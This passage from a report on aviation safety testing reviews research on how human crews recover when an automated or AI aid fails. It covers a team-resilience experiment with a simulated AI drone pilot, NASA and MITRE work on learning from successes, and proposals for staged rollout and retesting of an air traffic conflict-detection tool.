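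Grimm, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, tried to measure recovery continuously. In two experiments, with 22 and 30 teams, pairs of people worked with what they believed was an AI pilot to photograph targets from a simulated drone. A trained experimenter played the pilot, which let the researchers schedule its mistakes. In some failures, displays lost information, while in others the pilot misunderstood a message or left before the photographer had finished. The second experiment added power loss, a broken communication link and a combination of the earlier failures. Both experiments ended with a simulated cyberattack, but only the second experiment's statistical analysis included it.

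The researchers recorded 39 signals every second, covering messages, controls and the drone's movements, and calculated how varied their combinations were over the previous two minutes. A jump in variety meant the team was reorganising its work. For each failure, they noted when the first, most extreme and last unusual values occurred.

In both experiments, activity was more varied during failures than during routine flight. In the first, teams that reorganised sooner after the AI pilot's mistakes also tended to photograph targets more efficiently, although the correlations between reorganisation time and efficiency were modest, at about −0.3 for the drone's movements. The researchers had tested 192 correlations, of which about ten would look significant by chance, so they concentrated on the larger ones. In the second experiment, the relationship with efficiency did not reappear for the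 AI pilot's mistakes, but similar ones appeared for power loss and the cyberattack.

The second experiment also compared three kinds of training, with ten teams in each group. One group practised sharing information promptly, another learned that the AI pilot was imperfect and that they would need to be persistent with it, and the third had standard training. Warning teams about the AI pilot was expected to strengthen the link between fast reorganisation and good performance when the AI pilot made mistakes, but the link appeared when displays failed instead. This analysis compared correlations within the groups, so it does not show which training helped teams recover best.

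The timing measure has a more basic problem for certification, because a team that never took the photograph could still receive a recovery time. This is possible because Grimm and colleagues defined "unusual" relative to the rest of the same failure, so that every failure would produce all three times. Their separate resilience score, the improvement from the target affected by the failure to the next one, can be higher for a team that the failure hurt more. One team scored 938 and then 974, an improvement of 36, while another scored 622 and then 935, an improvement of 313.

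Grimm and colleagues recognise this and also sort teams by their performance on both targets. Teams most often did well on both, but 19 usually did poorly on both, and only nine typically recovered after a poor start. (The published counts add up to 57, although the experiments had 52 teams.) These differences are a good reason to report depth and recovery separately in an aviation trial. Teams also faced scheduled failures over successive missions, so the experiments provide little evidence of how a crew would handle its first surprise.

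### Which measures are missing?

The NASA report *Challenges, Research, and Opportunities for Human–Machine Teaming in Aviation* (Graydon, Holbrook and colleagues, 2025) calls for research on how whole human-machine teams perform, what effects dividing work in new ways has, and how well people in those teams can handle unforeseen dangers. According to the companion paper by Neogi and colleagues, these gaps matter because researchers have much more data on how people fail than on how they succeed, so designers can't predict what will be lost when a machine takes over a task.

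Safety assessments already depend on analysts' predictions of how the crew will respond to a failure, but Neogi and colleagues report that crews don't always respond as predicted. The industry has no established best-practice document for checking these predictions, although a committee has begun drafting guidance.

In one of the projects they review, Penn State researchers simulated a day of drone deliveries, with 60 flights and one battery that was losing capacity. None of the simulated monitoring arrangements detected the problem perfectly, and checks came too late when the workload rose. On an ordinary day, nobody would notice a skipped check because nothing would go wrong. In addition to the five measures, a trial should therefore record how many of the required checks controllers actually make in sessions without a fault.

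MITRE, a research organisation that works for the FAA, looked for practical ways to learn from success. Its approach, called Safety II, studies how people make things go right as well as why things go wrong. Coville, Guruswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Safety II White Paper*, cite MITRE's own literature review, which found many theories but few operational uses with an immediate benefit. They propose three methods:

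- mapping which safety barriers worked and which failed in an event
- asking 18 standard questions about how people and the system adapted
- comparing official guidance with what people report doing

These methods have been tried on runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it shouldn't be. The material included 1,700 reports and a close call at Austin, Texas, in February 2023. The methods can identify skills worth testing, such as the arriving crew's quick action at Austin. But they start from events that have already happened, so they can't score a tool that nobody has used yet. Reports also don't record how often the same action was available and nobody took it, and a recovery rate can't be calculated without that number.

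### Can anyone test for the unforeseen?

Testers can write a fault into a simulator only if someone has foreseen it, and Neogi and colleagues state that no design process will identify every hazard in a complex system. Gaps in planning are not rare. They cite a review of major incidents that pilots handled successfully, in which 55% involved an equipment malfunction, and more than 45% of those malfunctions had no checklist.

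The objection is correct that no trial can establish a failure rate for events that nobody can list, because there is no way to sample them. But a trial can include faults that the operator and the tool's designers did not foresee. An independent group could write the scenarios and keep them secret, as NATS does with its trainees' final exercises. The group could also combine faults that developers tested only separately.

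Success with varied faults is some, but not strong, evidence of a general ability. The pilots who had unpredictable practice with engine and rudder failures handled a new combination well but showed no clear advantage when the airspeed display was wrong. Failure is more informative, because if controllers cannot recover from a storm that the developers anticipated, the organisation already has enough reason to delay the tool.

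Simulated faults may also differ from real ones. *AIRHILT* (2025), which describes a simulator for testing conflict detection with pilots and controllers, notes that data on dangerous events are scarce and that it remains difficult to make simulated incidents match real ones. Some evidence therefore has to come after a system enters service. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites the argument that organisations should look for unexpected interactions during development and keep looking once the system is in operation.

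Introducing a system in stages limits the harm it can do while testers are still looking for problems. Neogi and colleagues suggest first using new kinds of aircraft for work such as firefighting and hurricane relief, where the public benefit could justify an unknown risk. The conflict tool could first run with its advice hidden from controllers, then advise them in one quiet sector with extra staff, and only later in busy sectors. The hidden stage would test the tool's predictions but not how controllers respond to them.

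Each stage should end when the tool has been tested in enough difficult conditions, not on a fixed date. Ryan (2026) reported in *Duffy* that the US transportation secretary promised in September that AI would enter the airspace gradually. SMART then expanded from three airports to the whole country in 50 days, all in autumn, so the rollout could not test it through a winter of snowstorms or a summer of thunderstorms.

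Once the tool is in service, the organisation can apply the trial's measures to real events, including successful recoveries, which Coville and colleagues want reporting systems to capture better. It should decide beforehand what result would make it restrict the tool, such as two late detections of the same kind of error. After several months, it should also retest controllers in the simulator, with a hidden fault and in a session without the tool, because a loss of skill may not appear in service records until the tool fails.
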